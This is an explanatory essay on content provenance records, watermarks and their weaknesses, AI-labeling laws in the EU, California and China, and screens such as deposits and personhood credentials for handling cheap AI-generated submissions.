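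A forger could still try photographing a fake image on a screen. Apple also checks for signs that the raw data didn't come from one of its sensors, but a photo of a screen does come from a real sensor. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the check looks for screens. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) raised the same point, and added that photographers' anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Photographers must also turn the mode on beforehand, which a journalist can do before a demonstration but a passer-by who sees a crash probably won't.

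### Records lost on the way

A provenance record helps only if it reaches the viewer. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA marker to eight large social platforms. According to the newspaper's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, only YouTube added a warning, which it hid in the video's description. All eight platforms removed the marker, so people who downloaded the clip could not use it to look up where the video came from.

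Part of the reason is probably that platforms usually compress videos, which changes the data, so the original hash no longer matches. To keep the history intact, a platform would have to keep the old manifest and sign a new one, as the newspaper's editing program did. Discarding the manifest is simpler, and it also removes locations that users may not have meant to share.

In another test, the publication Indicator uploaded hundreds of synthetic images and videos to YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Pinterest and LinkedIn. Most appeared without a proper label, according to Indicator's *Fake images of an X feature that hasn't launched*. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that results had improved by March 2026, when LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, though significant gaps remained elsewhere.

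Better labeling doesn't necessarily preserve provenance records. A platform can read a video's record on upload, add a label and discard the record, so viewers have to trust the platform's label. Records can also disappear before a file is uploaded. OpenAI's video generator Sora attached C2PA data to its videos, and its download button preserved the data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it.

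### Watermarks and fingerprints

C2PA has two ways to recover a lost record. The first is an invisible watermark, a pattern that software hides in the pixels or sound, which can contain a reference to the full record in an online database. The second is a fingerprint, which software calculates from the content without changing the file. Unlike hashes, the fingerprints of near-identical pictures are nearly identical, so software can search a database for a match.

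If a platform strips the record from the photo of the flooded street, a reader's software could use the watermark or the fingerprint to find the original record, provided the database holds it. But the match is only approximate. If someone altered the number on a house in the photo, both methods might still lead to the genuine record. The specification therefore forbids using them in place of the hash, and the reader has to compare her copy with the one in the record.

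Visible watermarks are easy to remove. Sora put its logo on every video, but Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reports that instructions for removing it were on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the app's release. NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* reports that a free tool removed the logo in about four minutes and left a slight blur.

Invisible watermarks survive ordinary compression much better than a manifest does, but they may not survive a deliberate attack. In 2023 Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added random noise to watermarked images, then used an AI model to remove the noise. The resulting images looked nearly the same, and the method removed one fairly tough watermark 93% to 99% of the time. Watermarks that shape the overall composition of a picture held up better. These figures may not apply to newer watermarks such as Google's SynthID.

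Provenance is harder still to prove for text. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification lets a program embed a manifest in plain text as invisible characters, but a student can remove them by retyping the essay. Also, no device can record the origin of writing as a camera records a scene. A word processor can sign a record showing that someone typed a paragraph, but the record can't show that she thought of it.

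### Who uses these records

Leica sold the first camera with Content Credentials in 2023, and Sony, Canon and Nikon have offered them on some professional models. Google has built C2PA into its Pixel camera app and photo editor, and OpenAI and TikTok also use the standard. In September 2026 Google's messaging app began displaying Content Credentials on Android phones. The app shows a file's history but doesn't judge whether the file is real, and it shows no history for files without credentials (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*).

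C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications in February. C2PA wants the standard to spread, and its count of organisations is a poor guide to how many pictures have a record when people see them. There seems to be no public figure for that. Because Apple decided to build its own scheme, a person checking photos may also need two tools.

Wider use of provenance records can put people who need to stay anonymous at risk. Masnick's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her distribution partners require C2PA software, which asked for her name and email address when she installed it. If those details end up in the record, they could expose her, even though she never used AI. She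 could strip the record, but then she couldn't use it to prove that the footage is genuine.

### What the law requires

Three large jurisdictions now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

| Where | Applies from | Who has to act | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 1 September 2025 | AI services and platforms | Visible labels and hidden marks, which platforms must look for |
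| European Union | 2 August 2026 | AI companies | Machine-readable marks in what their systems generate |
| European Union | 2 August 2026 | People and firms that publish deepfakes | Disclosure that AI was involved |
| California | 2 August 2026 | AI systems with over 1 million monthly users | Hidden marks, optional visible labels and a free checking tool |
| California | 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detecting provenance data in what users post |
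| California | 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | An option to add a hidden record |

The European duties come from Article 50 of the EU AI Act. AI systems on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* lists the exceptions. Tools that only assist with editing needn't mark their output, and the deepfake duty is lighter for satire and art. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a disclosure unless an editor has signed it off. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*. A company can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission finalised in June.

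The European marking rule also covers text, and Anthropic responded by watermarking the text its models generate. Masnick objects that a mark meaning "some AI was used on this" doesn't distinguish a non-native speaker who wanted help with grammar from someone who generated the whole text.

California's law doesn't cover text, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe's Article 50* reports that the free checking tools the law requires recognise only output from the company that runs them, so someone with a suspicious video might have to try several. The duties that start in 2027 matter more for the problem the *Post* found. Large platforms will have to detect provenance data and let users inspect it, and they must not knowingly strip it where they can technically avoid doing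 so. Lawmakers were already considering changes to the act when it took effect.

China has the strictest rules for platforms. A platform that finds a hidden mark must label the post as AI-generated. If there is no mark, it must label the post "possibly" AI-generated when the user declares that AI made it, and "suspected" when the platform only detects signs of AI. The rules also forbid removing or forging the marks.

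All of these laws help most with the many people who don't mean to deceive anyone, such as those who share a funny clip without knowing that AI made it. A forger can use her own computer to run a model that adds no marks. California's law also covers websites that offer such models for download, according to the National Law Review, but it doesn't remove the copies people already have. As more honest AI output is labeled, viewers may also start to assume that anything without a label is real.

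### If the mathematics fails

A signature is only as reliable as the cryptographic scheme behind it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had independently found mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography that internet users rely on. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. Both are moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

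Nobody outside the small group that knows the details can tell whether this matters for provenance records. The signature standards that C2PA's specification cites include RSA and two schemes based on elliptic curves, none of which is designed to resist quantum computers. If one of these is affected badly enough, a forger could calculate a camera maker's private key from its public one, as in the toy example with 33, and wouldn't need a flawed camera or a hacked phone.

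Old records would be at risk too. A time-stamp is a signature, so a forger who could fake one might sign a picture in 2028 and date it to 2024. An archive could guard against this by time-stamping its existing records again, under a post-quantum scheme, before anyone can forge the old stamps. The new stamp would show that the record existed by then.

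## What can replace cost as a screen, and who pays for it?

Provenance records can help someone judge a file, but they don't reduce the number of files to judge. Editors, courts and agencies still need a way to discourage junk submissions now that AI can write them in minutes. Long before AI, economists worked out when such a deterrent is worth having, mostly by thinking about welfare payments.

### Hassle as a sorting device

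Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, explained why it can make sense for a government to require tedious procedures before helping people. They called a requirement that only imposes a burden an "ordeal". Suppose a payment is worth 100 units of wellbeing to someone who badly needs it and 10 to someone who hardly does. An office that can't tell them apart can demand paperwork that reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units. The needy person still gains 89 units by applying, while the other would lose 1 and so doesn't apply.

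The paperwork itself produces nothing useful, so it is worth imposing only if it keeps out enough of the wrong people. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted ordeals that burden impostors much more than the people a programme is for. An insurer that pays only for hospital treatment does this fairly well, because most very ill people would rather be in hospital anyway.

Writing a legal complaint or a short story was also an ordeal, though nobody designed it to be one. If AI cuts the cost of the paperwork from 11 units to 1, both people apply. The needy person gains 10 units, the other person gains 9, and the office has to fund a second payment.

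Hassle doesn't always favour the needy. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, which describes an experiment with a cash programme in 400 Indonesian villages, notes that a rich person loses more earnings by spending an hour applying, but a poor person may suffer more hardship. It also found that a small hassle can sort people well when a proper check follows, because people who expect to fail the check don't think even a little trouble is worthwhile.

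### A $5 fee and a $5 deposit

Suppose an office pays $100 for each claim it accepts, and AI-written junk gets through 1% of the time. A junk claim then earns $1 on average, so a $5 fee makes filing one unprofitable. A sound claim that succeeds 90% of the time is worth $90 on average, so the fee should not deter anyone who has $5, but it does stop a claimant who has only $3 left until payday.

A deposit that the office returns when it accepts a claim changes the sums.

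| | Junk claim | Sound claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of acceptance | 1% | 90% |
| Average payment | $1 | $90 |
| Average cost of a $5 fee | $5 | $5 |
| Average cost of a $5 deposit | $4.95 | $0.50 |
| Cash needed on the day | $5 | $5 |

Replacing the fee with a refundable deposit saves a claimant with a sound case 90% of the cost, and a junk sender only 1%. It doesn't help the person with $3, who still has to pay the deposit up front. The office could let her pay later, but then a junk sender could lose and never pay. It could waive the deposit for poor people, but it would have to check who is poor, and applying for the waiver would be another ordeal.

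The office could also return the deposit for any serious claim, even one that fails, so that honest people needn't fear losing the deposit. Reviewers will sometimes mistake junk for a serious claim, but the deposit can still deter junk. If they return it on 30% of junk claims, a junk claim still costs $3.50 on average and earns $1. The deposit stops working only when they return it on about 80% of junk claims.

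The fee needed to deter junk claims depends on how well reviewers catch them. If the prize is $100 and 1% of junk claims succeed, any fee above $1 is enough. If better models raise the success rate to 6%, a junk claim earns $6 on average and a $5 fee no longer deters it. If the prize is $10,000, even a 1% chance is worth $100, and a fee above that would keep out many more people with sound claims.

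### What each screen stops

| Screen | What it stops best | Whom it also shuts out | How people get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fee | Bulk submissions with poor odds | People short of cash | Sending junk only where the prize is large |
| Refundable deposit | The same | People who can't spare the cash while they wait | Making junk look serious |
| Quota | Bulk submissions from one sender | Unusually productive people | Opening several accounts |
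| Lottery | Nothing, but it saves reviewers' time | Good submissions, at random | Entering many times |
| Identity or personhood check | One person posing as many | People without documents or with reason to hide | Renting other people's identities |
| Penalty for false statements | Lies that someone can prove | Honest people afraid of making a mistake | Sending junk that contains no lies |
| Reputation | Strangers with nothing to lose | Newcomers | Buying an established account |
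| AI reviewer | Faults the model can recognise | People whose good work looks odd to the model | Testing drafts on a similar model |

A lottery needs to be combined with one of the other screens. If an editor receives 100 good papers and 900 poor ones and draws 50 to read, she will get about 5 good ones, and anyone who submits 20 papers has 20 chances. Drawing lots makes more sense among submissions that have passed a basic check, when judging the remaining differences is mostly guesswork. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began doing this with small grants in 2022. A draw also removes the reward for extra polish, which Bichler and Gopal worry about.

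Penalties are easier than fees on people who have no money up front. If a false claim has a 1% chance of bringing a $500 fine, lying costs $5 on average, the same as the fee in the example. A truthful claimant pays nothing unless someone wrongly accuses her. But most junk is dull rather than false, so a penalty for lying won't deter it, and a fine does little to deter a person who can't pay it.

AI reviewers are the only screen in the table that gets cheaper as fast as junk submissions do, but authors can use them too. Even if a journal's model rejects 95% of weak papers, an author can have a similar model revise a paper until it passes, and the journal will end up with weak papers that suit its model. AI reviewers are therefore safer for catching faults that take real work to fix, such as missing data, than faults of style.

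Quotas need something that keeps one person from posing as many. arXiv's two-paper limit would do little if anyone could register ten accounts. Sites have usually tried to prevent this with email addresses and phone numbers, which people can get in bulk.

### One credential per person

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital certificate that lets its holder prove to a website that she is a real person without revealing who she is. An issuer, such as a government, enrols her using evidence that depends on the physical world, such as a passport. The issuer gives each person only one credential and periodically asks for renewed proof.

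When a user signs up to a site, her phone sends a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential and hasn't used it there before. The site knows her only by a pseudonym that works nowhere else. If the site bans her, she can't come back with the same credential under another name. Two sites can't tell that they have the same visitor, and the issuer can't tell where she went, even if all three pool their records.

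Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body decides who counts as a person. With five issuers, someone could hold five credentials, which is enough to run a few fake accounts but not to file the 7.7 million comments that one student filed in the net-neutrality case.

Fees, identity checks and AI detectors have all been criticized as screens. Fees burden poorer users most and don't stop the most profitable abuse. Checks of identity documents collect far more information than a site needs, and AI can fake the selfies used to verify them. AI detectors miss networks of fake accounts that only repost what real people wrote.

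A personhood credential doesn't show who wrote a text, because its holder can let AI write every word. It would help arXiv enforce its limit, but it wouldn't make the papers better.

The scheme assumes that AI can't pass for a person offline and can't break strong cryptography. The second assumption seems less safe after the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found, although issuers could move to the newer standards.

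Much of the burden falls on people who can't or won't get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. If most users have a credential, they may assume that anyone without one is a bot, much as a photo without a provenance record could come to look fake.

### Trials so far

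The largest trial is World, co-founded by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Adler, Hitzig and one other co-author of the 2024 paper also worked at OpenAI, though the paper doesn't endorse any particular system. World's Orb device photographs a person's face and irises to check that she hasn't enrolled before. Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026) gives World's own count as about 18 million people. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), anyone in those countries can download the app but must still visit an Orb to prove they are human.

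In October 2026 World opened a service that lets people on Zoom calls show that they aren't deepfakes. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reports that World offers to put its eye-scanning Orbs in clients' offices. Some of the first partners, or their cryptocurrency arms, had bought World's digital token, so their interest is weak evidence of demand. An employee whose boss installs an Orb may find it hard to refuse a scan.

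World has to check now and then that the person using a credential is the one who enrolled. According to its official description, the user's phone compares the faces. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft design in which a sealed part of a cloud server would compare them instead and would see the raw face data. The design may change, but it illustrates how stronger checks against lending a credential tend to require more personal data.

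Personhood checks are weakened when people lend out their credentials. Idena, an earlier system, had people all over the world take a test at the same moment so that nobody could take it twice. According to Porcelli, people then rented their Idena keys to "puppeteers" who controlled many at once. A personhood check can therefore turn back into a fee, equal to whatever a poor person will accept for the use of her identity. If that fee is $5 a month and each credential allows only two submissions, it deters junk worth $1 per submission but not a scam worth $1,000. When a site bans a rented credential, its owner loses access, while the person renting it can switch to someone else's.

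Porcelli also criticises schemes that rely on a phone number or an existing account, because such schemes cost an attacker no more than they cost a user. Nichols and Zeckhauser would have rejected them for much the same reason.

In the European Union, each member state has to offer residents a digital wallet that can hold official identity data. Porcelli proposes that the wallet show this data once, to a single registered issuer, which would sign and return a limited number of tokens without seeing them. The browser would spend one token at each site, and the site would learn only that some person vouched for the visitor. This is still a proposal, and its limit on tokens depends on wallets allowing each person only one pseudonym at the issuer, which they don't yet do.

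Age checks in the United States show what happens without such precautions. Porcelli cites research on states that require pornography and other sites to verify visitors' ages. One company provided the checks for more than 60% of the sites that verified age, and it often required face photos, identity documents and the name of the site the person wanted to visit. A personhood check built this way would create a record of what people read.

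### Paying for proof of human work

Some buyers will pay extra to know that a person made something. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, call this extra amount a "human-provenance premium" and expect it in three kinds of work. Buyers may want another person's attention (therapy), the trace of a maker's hand (pottery), or someone who answers for mistakes (medicine).

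The evidence is strongest for the value people place on human making. In several experiments, people valued identical objects more when they were labeled as made by a person. In real-money auctions, buyers bid much less for artworks even when AI had played only a small part. If that holds in ordinary markets, an artist who uses AI for one small step has a strong reason to hide it, as copyright applicants do.

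McGurk and Khachaturov admit that they can't yet document their bolder prediction, that demand for human-made work will rise as its price rises. They also weaken Burk's comparison with handmade goods by pointing out that factories drove down many hand workers' earnings and eventually displaced them, and that only a minority ever sold at a premium. A few human novelists may likewise charge more while most earn less. Whoever controls the proof of human origin would have power over those few, so McGurk and Khachaturov want certification to protect workers as well as shoppers, with credentials that workers can carry between platforms.

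### From creation to source

In *The OnlyFans Economy*, Joralemon (2026) argues that intellectual property law is shifting from rewarding creation to certifying where things come from. Copyright and patents matter less when creation is easy, and trademarks and rights over a person's name, face or voice matter more. A 2024 Tennessee law, for instance, protects people's voices against AI imitations.

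His evidence comes from OnlyFans, a platform best known for pornography, where subscribers pay individual performers. AI can now generate such material in any quantity, yet the platform paid creators $5.8 billion in 2024. Joralemon concludes that subscribers pay to know they are dealing with a particular, verified person. He describes a "triple lock" that protects this value, in which the platform verifies the performer's identity, keeps her material and messages inside its own system, and uses copyright to remove copies elsewhere.

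The figure shows that the market survived, but not why. Total payments in 2024 can't show what creators would have earned without AI competition, and the models have improved since. Subscribers may also assume that the platform has checked more than it has. Some creators' agencies hire people to write messages in the performer's name, so a verified account doesn't guarantee that she is the one replying. Copyright also still matters, because the third lock depends on it.

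Joralemon cites industry data suggesting that the top 1% of creators take about 30% of the revenue and that the median creator earns about $131 a month. Services that search for stolen copies cost from roughly $45 to $500 a month, so a typical creator could spend a third or more of her income on one. OnlyFans takes a 20% cut, far less than record companies traditionally took. Joralemon concedes that copyright never treated most individual artists well either.

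Under the law he describes, a newspaper can sue when a chatbot invents a story and attributes it to the paper, but an author generally has no trademark claim when an AI system uses her work and names nobody. An illustrator with a distinctive style but no famous name gets very little protection from either rule.

### A public notary

Joralemon worries most that private companies will decide who can prove authenticity. Most cameras that sign their pictures were expensive when he wrote, with a Nikon at about $2,700 and a Leica at over $10,000. Editing software that keeps the record intact can cost $70 a month, and the companies that issue certificates set their own fees.

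He proposes that the Library of Congress, which houses the Copyright Office, act as a public "digital notary". Creators could register an identity with a time-stamp, platforms could check it through a public service, and the Library would set fees low enough for people who can't afford an Adobe subscription. C2PA already lets checking software trust several issuers, so the Library could operate alongside private ones.

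Joralemon's public notary would help with certificates but not with cameras, although Google's Pixel 10 phone could already sign pictures when he wrote. It would also replace dependence on companies with dependence on the state. Joralemon hopes the notary would serve whistleblowers, but someone exposing a government agency may not want to register with another part of the government. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress and the head of the Copyright Office, which suggests that a public notary would need strong legal protection from whoever is in power. Having several competing issuers, as Adler and colleagues prefer, seems safer than relying on either one company or the state.

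### Decay, redesign or wider access

*How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Hartzog and Silbey, argues that AI damages universities, courts and the press even when people use it as intended. They say that people who hand over skilled work lose the skill, that automated decisions leave out the points at which someone could object, and that workers who consult a machine have less to do with each other. They call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", and better screens would not satisfy them.

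The best reply to Hartzog and Silbey draws on their own view that the "real superpower" of institutions is the ability to evolve. They mention the March of Dimes, an American charity that fought polio and turned to birth defects and infant mortality once there was a vaccine. Courts and universities have begun to adapt too. Some of the older procedures also worked badly, since judges in Los Angeles were approving defective debt claims without AI. Hartzog and Silbey would answer that adaptation depends on the expertise and argument that AI removes. Their claim is therefore strongest where AI replaces the people who decide, and much weaker where it gives them a better summary of the file.

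*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) summarises Lovén's argument that AI has made competent-looking judgment abundant, including ranking, selecting and certifying. Courts, journals and licensing bodies exist to produce judgment, so they now compete with software. Lovén thinks they should rebuild around four things that stay scarce: verified signals, legitimacy, authentic provenance, and a community's capacity to accept decisions that machines help to make.

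One answer is that a person must still turn a machine's evaluation into a decision. An AI can score a grant application in seconds, but someone must have the authority to refuse the money and answer for the refusal. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* separates evaluation from decision for this reason. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) goes further, claiming that only the "counterfeit" of judgment has become easy to produce. That is too strong for mathematics, where software can check a machine's proof completely, but it still fits most of what courts do. Legitimacy is also hard to rebuild on purpose, since a court can't make the losing side accept a ruling by buying better software.

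Others see cheap output mainly as a gain. The editorial *Scarcity, regulation, and the abundance society* describes technologies that democratise production while the law still assumes scarcity. This view has some support in the courts, where more than twice as many people without lawyers now reach an early settlement. The strongest objection is that easier filing doesn't create more judges. If a court can decide 400 cases a year and receives 800, half the people who file will wait, whoever they are. Early settlements avoid this limit because they don't need a ruling, but a defendant has less reason to settle if she knows the case won't reach a judge for years.

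The word "scarce" warrants suspicion in all these arguments. *Fables of scarcity in IP* notes that people have long presented desirable things as scarce whether or not they were. Companies that sell proof of humanity gain if everyone believes such proof is rare and necessary. Before buying it, an editor or agency could ask whether they need to know that a person wrote a submission, or only whether the submission is good.
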